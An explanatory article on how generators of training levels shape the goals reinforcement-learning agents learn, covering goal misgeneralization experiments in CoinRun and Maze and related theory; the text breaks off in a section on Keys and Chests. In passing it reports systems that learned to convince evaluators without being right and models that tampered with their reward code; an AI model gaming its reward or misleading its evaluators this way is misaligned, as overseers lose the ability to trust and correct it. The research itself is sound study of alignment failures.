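# How Procedural Generation and Domain Randomization Shape the Goals Agents Learn

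## How agents are trained on generated environments

Procedural generation and domain randomization train an agent on many automatically generated versions of an environment instead of one. Procedural generation comes from video games, and domain randomization comes from robotics. Researchers adopted both to help agents handle situations they had not met in training. But the choice of what to vary also affects the goals an agent learns. An agent rewarded only for reaching a prize can learn to run to one corner instead if the prize is in that corner in every training maze. Its training will never correct this, because running to the corner always earns the reward.

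### Agents, levels and generators

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It chooses according to its policy, usually a neural network, which gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. For example, if a reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 adds about 0.90 to the return after 10 steps and about 0.61 after 50. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected return.

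A level is one concrete environment, such as a single maze with its walls, its prize and its starting square. A generator is a program, with its settings, that produces levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, describe one for a game called Maze, in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. A simplified version of it needs four settings:

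- Wall layout: a maze-drawing algorithm lays out new corridors for every level, in grids from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares.
- Start position: the mouse begins on a random open square.
- Goal position: the cheese lies on a random open square, or always in the top right corner.
- Colours: the walls, floor and cheese take colours from a list, or keep the same ones throughout.

These settings determine the level distribution, which is how often each possible level appears in training. A randomized feature is one that the generator varies independently of everything else. A fixed feature is the same in every training level or always accompanies the reward. If the cheese is always in the top right corner, its position is a fixed feature, even though the generator can still produce an enormous number of different mazes.

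### Why one environment was not enough

For years researchers commonly trained and tested their agents in the same environment, usually an Atari game. High scores on these games could overstate what an agent had learned. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) cites an algorithm called Brute, which searches for a good sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. In results from 2015, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

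Zhang and colleagues showed how far memorization can go by training agents on sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mazes. Agents reached the best possible training score on every set, but those trained on only ten mazes did badly on new ones. The researchers then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, so agents could only memorize which objects gave a positive reward in each maze. On small training sets, the agents still came close to a perfect training score. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found the same weakness in a dungeon game modelled on Zelda. Agents trained on one hand-designed level averaged 6.97 out of a possible 8 points on that level, but −0.45 on another hand-designed level, which is worse than the 0.17 scored by pressing buttons at random.

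The obvious remedy was to train agents on more levels than they could memorize, which was practical only with a generator. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In this platform game, a character starts at the far left and has to get past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. They found substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels and noticeable overfitting even at 16,000, and agents did best when every episode used a new level.

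CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, which Cobbe and colleagues published in 2019 to measure how quickly agents learn and how well they generalize. The generators vary the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear as much as each game's rules allow. The standard test trains an agent on 500 levels and then scores it on the full distribution. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In another experiment, the team put the levels in a fixed order, and agents had to complete each level before moving to the next. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the team shuffled the order, the results showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

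Procgen is good for detecting agents that have memorized their levels, but it was not designed to detect agents that have learned the wrong objective. In CoinRun, the generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles but always places the coin at the far right. The coin's fixed position hardly affects a test of memorization, since the agent still has to cross terrain it has never seen, but it strongly affects which objective the agent learns. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

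Justesen and colleagues had already warned that agents trained on generated levels can overfit "to the distribution of generated levels" rather than just to individual levels. Their generator for Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, always puts the goal in the top row. The trained agent always headed for the goal, and they suspected that the fixed position had made navigation easy. The agent won 57 percent of the hardest generated levels and none of the hand-designed ones. These losses are not evidence that it learned a wrong goal, because one hand-designed level had a river in the starting row, which the generator never produced, and the team could not fully explain the failures on the others.

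Generators have since spread well beyond games. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that makes research problems for AI agents designed to invent machine-learning algorithms. A configuration file of about a dozen lines specifies the field, the datasets and the parts of the code that the agent may change, and these options can be combined into billions of tasks. As with game levels, the designer decides which features vary.

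### Domain randomization

Roboticists came to the same technique while working on a different problem. Reinforcement learning may need millions of trials, which on a physical robot would take thousands of hours and might break it. A simulator is fast and safe, but it differs from reality in many small ways. Real gears have slack, real parts wear out, and real camera images don't match the output of a simple renderer. Roboticists call these differences collectively the reality gap. Sim-to-real transfer is the use of a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot.

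To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, made the simulator more varied rather than more accurate. They hypothesized that with enough variation, the real world would look to a neural network like one more version of the simulation. They acknowledge similar earlier work, such as randomizing friction or training a drone in varied simulated hallways. Their system was not a reinforcement-learning agent but a network that learned from labelled images to locate an object on a table through a single camera. They randomized the textures of everything in view, the lights, the camera's position, and the number and shape of the other objects on the table. Though trained without any real photographs of the task, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using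 it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The team's choices about what to vary affected what the network learned. Every object had a random texture, so the network could not rely on colour and had to use size and shape. When the team left the extra objects out of training, the average error on cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm. The team deliberately kept the table at the same height in every image, because a single uncalibrated camera cannot easily tell a near object from a low one. With the height fixed, the network only had to find a position on a flat surface.

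*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalizes the principle by treating each image as determined by two independent quantities: $x$, the properties that matter for the task, such as an object's pose, and $e$, the properties that do not, such as its texture. Training averages the error over many values of both. If the right answer does not depend on $e$, this averaging pushes the network towards predictions that ignore it. The formula takes the division into $x$ and $e$ as given, but in practice the designer has to make it. If an irrelevant property never varies, or varies only in step with a relevant one, training does not push the network to ignore it, and the network may rely on it.

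*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual procedure in robotics. Engineers build a simulator that closely resembles the real robot, calibrate it, and then randomize it so that the variations cover the conditions the robot might meet in the real world. They train a policy for the best average performance across these variations, then run it on the robot without further training.

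Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use "domain randomization" for any reinforcement learning on levels sampled from a fixed distribution. Their own levels are small mazes with a mouse and some cheese. In this broad sense, the designer chooses a distribution and each level's parameters are drawn from it at random, so the robotics method differs little from the one used in games.

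### What settles the result of training

Write $\theta$ for a level, $\Lambda$ for the level distribution and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the reward function $R$. Training on generated levels then tries to find a policy that makes this average large:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\left[V^R(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

The formula contains two of the three things that determine what an agent learns. The reward function $R$ determines what counts as success within a level, and the level distribution $\Lambda$ determines which successes enter the average and how much weight each gets. A reward for touching the cheese is well defined for a maze with the cheese in the bottom left corner, but if the generator never produces such a maze, that part of the reward function has no influence on the policy.

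Many policies can reach the same average, or nearly the same, so the formula alone does not determine which one the agent learns. That also depends on the learning algorithm. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and to chance factors such as the network's random initial weights.

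Designers usually put their intentions into the reward function and treat the level distribution as a matter of robustness. The terminology encourages this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, treat "reward function" and "goal" as the same thing in their formal definitions. The Procgen and robotics papers discuss variety as protection against memorization and the reality gap, which is right for those purposes. But an agent receives only the rewards from particular levels, not the reward function itself, so choosing where the cheese can appear also partly specifies the agent's task.

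The design of a generator can also make such decisions hard to examine. In Procgen, a single number, the seed, determines the entire level. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue that purely procedural benchmarks limit the precision of research, and recommend adding factors that an experimenter can control. They were writing about generalization broadly, but the same problem affects research on goals, because someone who can only change the seed cannot move the cheese while keeping the walls fixed.

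### Capability failures, wrong rewards and wrong goals

A trained agent can fail in a new level for different reasons. Langosco and colleagues illustrate two of them in a small grid maze, with an agent that has learned to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal. If the start is moved, an agent that has only memorized its route gets stuck. Its skills do not carry over, which makes this a capability failure. If the goal is moved instead, another agent may walk efficiently to where the goal used to be. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something its designer did not intend.

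The designer here wants the agent to reach the goal square, wherever it lies, and the reward function correctly rewards exactly that. The agent has instead learned a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a failure of capability, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong objective can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an incapable agent can only cause accidents.

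Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by an agent acting to maximize some reward function or by a device following some fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment but the first explanation fits its path better. In the grid maze, the test gave a probability above 0.99 that the agent walking to the old goal was acting towards an objective, and about 0.07 for the agent that got stuck. The test works in a small grid, but they concede that it quickly becomes impossible to compute in large environments and that it needs a prior over possible objectives, which is generally hard to define.

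Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count a model as capable of a task if it would need only a little further tuning to become good at it, compared with learning from scratch. The condition matters in borderline cases. Suppose the mouse runs to the empty corner because it cannot recognize cheese anywhere else. This is goal misgeneralization by the first definition, since the mouse is competently going somewhere, but by the stricter one it depends on how quickly the mouse could learn to go for the cheese.

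Reward misspecification is a separate fault, in the reward function itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. The systems did what the feedback favoured, but the feedback was a poor proxy for what people wanted. Langosco and colleagues note that behaviour that exploits a badly written reward scores high on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores low. For example, if the designer had carelessly written a reward for standing in the top right corner, a mouse standing there without any cheese would receive the full reward.

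Terminology varies between sources. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misspecification to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, which several goals fit equally well on the training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead lists under-specification as a frequent cause of misspecification. Both papers accept that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a flawless reward function, and that misspecification and goal misgeneralization can occur in the same system. The DeepMind paper gives the example of models trained in environments that rewarded flattering the user, which occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

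Here, "goal" refers to a pattern of behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, an agent has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing the corresponding task well. The definition doesn't require planning, an internal representation of the goal or a "desire" to reach it, and it has no bearing on whether the agent experiences anything. A network that has only learned which turns lead towards the top right corner has the goal of reaching that corner as fully as one that plans a route in advance. An agent can therefore have several goals at once. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a successful mouse has both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner, and its behaviour in training gives no grounds for preferring either description.

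## How a generator leaves two goals indistinguishable

When the cheese is in the same corner of every training maze, the mouse earns the same reward whether it pursues the cheese or the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in a few mazes, pursuing the cheese earns slightly more, but the difference may still be too small to affect which goal the mouse learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when the difference is too small by sorting levels by whether they can distinguish the two goals.

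### Levels that separate two goals

The environment has free parameters and is formally an underspecified Markov decision process. It consists of a set of possible levels, the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and rules that fix how an episode starts in each level and what each action does there. The reward function is not part of the environment, so the intended goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde R$ can be compared in the same set of levels.

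In any level, some policies are optimal for the proxy goal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return under $\tilde R$. A level is non-distinguishing if all of these policies are also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A maze with the cheese in the top right corner is non-distinguishing, because every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese.

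A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than a chosen amount $C$. For example, if the cheese is in the bottom left corner, a mouse that runs to the top right gets no reward. The definition requires only one such policy, so a distinguishing level may not penalize every agent that pursues the proxy. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the top right corner, the cheese lies on one of them, and eating it does not end the episode. A mouse heading for the corner might eat the cheese on its way and earn the same reward as a mouse seeking the cheese.

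When $C$ is zero, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger $C$, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there loses some reward, for example through a short detour, but never more than $C$. The classification also depends on which two goals are being compared. A level with cheese in the bottom left corner separates "go to the cheese" from "go to the top right corner", but if the cheese is the only yellow object in the maze, the level does not separate "go to the cheese" from "go to something yellow".

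### A coin at the end of a corridor

A simple corridor can show what happens when levels that distinguish two goals are rare. The agent starts in the middle, with a coin at one end. The episode ends when the agent reaches either end, and the agent earns 1 if the coin is there and 0 otherwise. Rewards are undiscounted for simplicity. The generator puts the coin at the right end in 99 percent of training levels and at the left end in 1 percent. The intended goal is to reach the coin, and the proxy goal is to reach the right end.

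An agent that always goes right has an average training return of $0.99\times1+0.01\times0=0.99$. One that always goes to the coin gets 1.00. Since training rarely finds the best policy, the theory assumes that it may end with any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, training may end with the policy that always goes right. Now suppose that after training the coin is at the left end 90 percent of the time.

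| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to the coin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Go to the coin, but get stuck in 1 level in 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Always go right | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The slightly clumsy coin-seeker and the agent that always goes right have the same training score, and they would also score the same on new levels from the same generator. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at which levels each agent fails.

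Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes the example. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best training return pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and falls short of the best deployment return by more than $\beta C$. In the corridor, $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.9. Going right when the coin is on the left forfeits the whole reward of 1, so these levels are distinguishing for any $C$ below 1. The deployment shortfall is 0.9, which exceeds $0.9C$.

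The proof constructs the policy one level at a time:

- In each non-distinguishing level, pick any policy that is optimal for the proxy. By definition, it loses nothing under the intended goal.
- In each distinguishing level, pick a policy that is optimal for the proxy and loses more than $C$. By definition, there is one.
- In training, the combined policy loses reward only in a share $\alpha$ of levels, and at most 1 in each, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$ and therefore within the tolerance.
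- In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels, so its average loss exceeds $\beta C$.

This construction works because Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the policy observe which level it is in. They also assume that the reward stays correct in levels that distinguish the two goals, so the result does not depend on a faulty reward.

The condition $\alpha\le\varepsilon$ covers the worst case, in which pursuing the proxy loses the entire reward. Smaller losses can go uncorrected even when distinguishing levels are common. If pursuing the proxy never reduces the return by more than 0.1 in a training level, distinguishing levels could make up 20 percent of training and the average loss would still be at most 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that an idealized form of training that minimizes worst-case regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's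 own, would rule out such proxy-pursuing policies.

### When the tie is exact

If the generator never puts the coin at the left end, $\alpha$ is zero and going right is exactly optimal in training. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution available for training. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the definition applies to any kind of training.

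They also define a goal as substantially divergent from the intended one if, under some distribution, every policy that is optimal for it does very badly by the intended goal. They show in Lemma 1 that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

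To prove this, Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for the divergent goal everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for the intended goal throughout training, so the method may produce it. In some new distribution, however, it pursues the divergent goal just as competently but performs very badly on the intended one. The proof requires only half of the ambiguity condition, that every agent optimal for the divergent goal in training is also optimal for the intended goal there. The same one-way relation defines a non-distinguishing level.

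Further training can separate two goals that are nearly tied, but not two that are exactly tied. In the corridor with 1 percent of coins on the left, training to within 0.005 of the best return would rule out the policy of always going right. If every coin is on the right, no amount of training on that reward would rule it out.

Neither result gives the probability of misgeneralization. Lemma 1 assumes that the training method may produce any optimal agent, so the result could be an agent with the intended goal or one with the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they show only that misgeneralization is possible and do not model the learner's biases. A learning algorithm strongly biased towards coins could produce an agent that seeks the coin even if every training coin were on the right. According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach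 robust skills and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal during training but not afterwards. They add that these conditions are not sufficient.

### Underspecification and unidentifiable rewards

The same problem occurs outside reinforcement learning, in networks that learn from labelled examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, for tasks in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The networks did about equally well on held-out data but performed differently on stress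 tests, which check a specific property that matters in use.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which relying on the wrong feature improves the training score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the image, in which case a network would need to use the ink to get the best possible score on that data. D'Amour and colleagues expect identically trained networks to share a structural defect, whereas underspecification lets them differ.

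Agreement between training runs is still weak evidence of a structural cause, because a learner with a consistent bias can settle on the same one of two equally rewarded goals every time. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found the same proxy behaviour across several random seeds, even though going to the coin would have earned just as much in training.

Langosco and colleagues also compare goal misgeneralization to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this difficulty into two parts. Representational unidentifiability is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what the agent does in any environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when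 two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in those the observer has seen.

Their example is an agent in a small maze that always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and prefer shortest paths that pass through y. The observer cannot tell which from this maze alone, but can find out by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

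Amin and Singh then tested how well an observer could recover rewards by watching a simulated agent in 10 by 10 mazes. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best method they tried still had an error of more than 5 on the worst square. After 25 randomly generated mazes, the lowest error was 0.97, and progress seemed to have stalled. The error after 25 mazes was 0.27 when an algorithm chose each maze to be as informative as possible, from only ten random candidates. Those candidates came from one of the same generators that supplied the random mazes.

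Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents with entropy regularization, which rewards them for keeping their choices partly random. They prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments can reveal its reward function up to an added constant.

These results do not carry over directly, because inferring a reward from behaviour is a different task from using a reward to produce behaviour. But in both cases, an environment helps distinguish competing goals only if they require different behaviour in it.

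### Constants, correlations and truncated ranges

A generator can leave two goals indistinguishable by holding a feature constant, varying two features together, or varying a feature over too narrow a range.

The coin's position in CoinRun and the cheese's position in the maze are constants. A generator can hold several properties constant at once, and randomizing one may leave others fixed. Suppose the cheese is always yellow, wedge-shaped and in the top right corner, and nothing else in the maze is yellow or wedge-shaped. A mouse could learn to look for any one of these properties, any pair of them or all three, which makes seven possible goals. Placing the cheese at random rules out the four that involve the corner, but the mouse could still be looking for yellow things, wedge-shaped things or yellow wedges.

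A correlation is harder to notice because both features vary. A generator might put the cheese on a random square and always make the floor under it brighter. A designer who checked each setting separately would find both cheese and bright squares all over the maze. They would have to check the two together to see that they always coincide, and that "go to the bright square" fits every level. This could easily happen by accident if the program uses one random number to place both. The surgical ink is a looser correlation. Only some lesions had markings, but those lesions were more often diagnosed as cancer.

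A feature has a truncated range when it varies in training, but less widely than it will later. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right of the maze and tried regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Such an agent may have learned to go to the right part of the maze and look for cheese there, which works well in training.

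The range can also be a range of difficulty. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all right. The system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and both are optimal in training. The two predictions differ on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to spot. The training data covers many programs, but none on which the engineer would be wrong.

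These patterns don't have to hold in every level. By Theorem 1, the proxy can still be within the training tolerance when a feature accompanies the reward in only 99 percent of levels.

### Features an agent learns to ignore

Randomizing everything is also a risky default. If a feature varies independently of the reward during training, the agent gains nothing by learning to use it, which is a problem if the feature matters later.

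The expected return shows why. Let $z$ be a feature, such as the colour of the floor, that affects neither the reward nor the results of any action, and suppose the generator draws it independently of everything else in the level. Write $\pi_z$ for the policy that always acts the way $\pi$ does when the feature has the value $z$. Then

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)=\sum_z p(z)\,V^R(\pi_z;\Lambda)\le\max_z V^R(\pi_z;\Lambda)$$

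where $p(z)$ is how often the generator picks each value. An average cannot exceed its largest term. So if a mouse does best when the floor is blue, it would do at least as well overall by acting on every floor as if it were blue. Taking the colour into account never raises the average return, and it lowers the return if some colours make the mouse act worse than others.

Suppose a designer randomizes floor colours so that the mouse can find cheese on a floor of any colour. Later, someone marks wet patches of floor in red and wants the mouse to walk around them. The mouse has learned from thousands of training mazes to treat red floor like any other floor. For the same reason, the random textures that Tobin and colleagues used would be poor training for a robot that had to fetch the red block.

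An agent can benefit from detecting a randomized feature that changes what its actions do. If a robot simulator varies friction, for example, the best way to push an object may change with it. A designer who wants the mouse to avoid red floor should vary the floor's colour in the generator and penalize red patches in the reward. To choose what to randomize, the designer therefore has to judge what each feature will mean after training, even if it means nothing yet.

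### The level distribution as a prior

The average that training maximizes can also be written as a sum over levels:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)=\sum_{\theta}\Lambda(\theta)\,V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

This has the same form as the expected payoff for a decision-maker who does not know which world they are in and assigns probability $\Lambda(\theta)$ to world $\theta$. The level distribution so acts as a prior, meaning the probabilities held before seeing any evidence. The designer may have put 99 percent of the coins on the right for convenience, but the best policy for that distribution acts as if coins really are there 99 percent of the time.

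This matters most when the agent cannot see the level clearly. Fill the corridor with fog, so that the agent gets one glimpse of the coin and the glimpse shows the correct end only 90 percent of the time. Following the glimpse earns 0.90 on average, whereas always going right earns 0.99. Even when the coin appears to be on the left, it is more likely to be on the right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{seen left})=\frac{0.99\times0.1}{0.99\times0.1+0.01\times0.9}\approx0.92$$

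A perfectly trained agent would therefore ignore the glimpse and go right, even with no training tolerance. If 90 percent of the coins were on the left in deployment, it would earn 0.10, while an agent that followed the glimpse would still earn 0.90. This is a structural failure in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, because the proxy of going right earns more in training than following the glimpse. The designer would have to put the coin on the left in more than 10 percent of training levels to make following the glimpse the best policy.

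*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that an agent trained on a limited number of levels is in effect uncertain about which environment it will face next, even if it can see its current state perfectly. The paper models this as a decision problem with hidden information, which it calls an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). The expected return at test time is then an average over possible environments, weighted by a posterior, meaning their probabilities given the training evidence. In contrast, the designer sets $\Lambda$ in advance. Comparing $\Lambda$ to a prior is therefore an analogy, and it does not imply that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent calculates probabilities over worlds.

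The analogy also has a limit when a level has a weight of zero. If 1 percent of coins are on the left, following a glimpse is the best policy as long as the glimpse is correct more than 99 percent of the time. If no coins are on the left, levels with the coin there contribute nothing to the sum, and following even a perfect glimpse earns no more than always going right.

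## Game experiments in which object placement set the goal

In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the far right, so an agent gets the same training reward whether it seeks the coin or runs to the end of the level. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) tested which goal agents learn. To their knowledge, no earlier experiment had explicitly demonstrated an agent learning the wrong goal in this way, which they called an objective robustness failure. In their revised 2022 paper, with Langosco as first author, they called it goal misgeneralization.

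The team adapted three Procgen games and trained agents on each with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents received small images of the screen as input and usually trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The team then ran the trained agents in levels after changing something that had stayed constant throughout training.

### CoinRun

The agents that ignored the moved coin had trained on the standard game. In the test, the coin was in a random but reachable place, and these agents still got past the obstacles and enemies on their way to the end of the level.

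Agents sometimes hit the coin by chance while running and jumping to the right, so a raw score is hard to interpret. An invisible coin provides a baseline, because it still counts when collected but the agent can only touch it by chance. If an agent collects no more visible coins than invisible ones, it is probably not steering towards the coin.

Even the team's agents that had trained only with the coin at the far right missed it less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so the coin may have weakly attracted them. The part of the network that predicts future reward also responded to the coin occasionally, though it responded more to the wall at the end of the level.

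The team then trained separate agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time, and tested all of them with the coin always in a random place. They recorded a failure of capability if an agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end.

Agents ran past the coin less often as random placement became more common. Most of the improvement came from using random placement 2 percent of the time, which cut this failure to about a third of its rate without random placement. Agents died or stalled more often, possibly because reaching a coin on an arbitrary platform is harder than running right.

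With the coin moved in only 2 percent of episodes, an agent that always ran to the end would have missed fewer than 2 coins in 100, since it would have collected a few of the moved ones by accident. Training evidently corrected most of even that small loss. But 2 percent is not a general threshold. In later corner-cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained with ordinary domain randomization earned low returns no matter how widely the displaced cheese's position could vary.

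Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents from different random seeds, using almost 100 million levels, and scored each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. Their average reward was nearly identical when the coin was invisible, so any reward they earned probably came from bumping into it by accident. This is clearer evidence of indifference to the coin than the first team's baseline provided.

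Shah and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin moved often but only within a limited stretch at the end, instead of rarely but anywhere. Varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for agents to later collect coins wherever they were. Since the generator placed coins in steps of 10 percent, those agents had seen only three horizontal positions in training, at 80, 90 and 100 percent of the level's length.

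With the first remedy, nearly all training levels fit both goals, but the few that don't can place the goals far apart. The second remedy separates the goals in about two thirds of levels, but never by more than a fifth of the level. Both remedies worked in CoinRun, so the generator did not have to cover every position an agent would later meet, though the Maze results are less encouraging.

### Cheese in the corner

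The standard Maze game puts the cheese on a random square. Koch and colleagues, following an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, trained a mouse on a version where the cheese was always in the top right corner, then tested it on the standard game. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The team tested cheese regions of "size" 1 to 16 and found that agents continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The 2022 paper does not specify whether size means the length of a side or the number of squares. A region of size 16 would contain 256 squares under the first reading, but would be only a 4 by 4 patch under the second.

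In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied 15 of the networks that the first team had trained. They describe network $n$ as having trained with cheese in the top right $n\times n$ squares, so a region's size is its side length. On the 25 by 25 game grid, a region of size 5 covers 4 percent of the squares and one of size 15 covers 36 percent. Because the mazes vary in size, a given region can take up all of the smallest mazes and only a corner of the largest.

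Mini and colleagues report that networks trained with cheese in regions of size 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 by 5 squares at all. With size 2, the cheese had moved during training, but not far enough to make a difference. In the CoinRun replication, by contrast, three nearby coin positions were enough. The games, networks and learning algorithms all differ, so there is no single obvious cause for the different results. Designers therefore cannot assume that a range of positions that is safe in one game will be safe in another.

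Mini and colleagues focused on the size-5 network. They drew 10,000 mazes and kept those in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, leaving out any with the cheese inside the top right 5 by 5 squares. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239 mazes. In the others it often went towards the corner, although in some it reached neither.

A simple statistical model could partly predict the choice from three distances: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The model was right about whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese near the fork or near the corner. Straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted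 for the number of steps, although the mouse has to walk around walls and can't follow the straight line. The network pursued the cheese in some levels and the corner in others, depending on the layout, so it is too simple to say that it learned to go to the corner.

The study also offers evidence on whether a mouse that ignores the cheese can see it. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network whose values tracked the cheese's position. Each channel is a grid of numbers that the network computes from the image. Across 200 mazes, replacing those values with values from another maze changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 40 percent of the time if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but only 11 percent of the time if it was in the same place.

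The size-5 network therefore detects where the cheese is and uses that information, so when it heads for the corner, the cause is not simply a failure to detect cheese elsewhere. The size-1 network may not detect cheese at all, since it could earn every reward in training without doing so.

### Keys and Chests

In CoinRun and Maze, the proxy fits the training reward perfectly. It fits less closely in the third game, where the ratio of keys to chests changes between training and testing. Matthew Barnett suggested this game in 2019, and Koch and colleagues built it by adapting the Procgen game Heist. The agent walks through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

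Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In a training level with 4 keys and 8 chests, the agent can open at most 4 chests, and that limit drops by one for every key it misses. There is always another chest to open, so finding keys is the hard part. In a test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, the agent can still open at most 4 chests, but half of the keys have no use.

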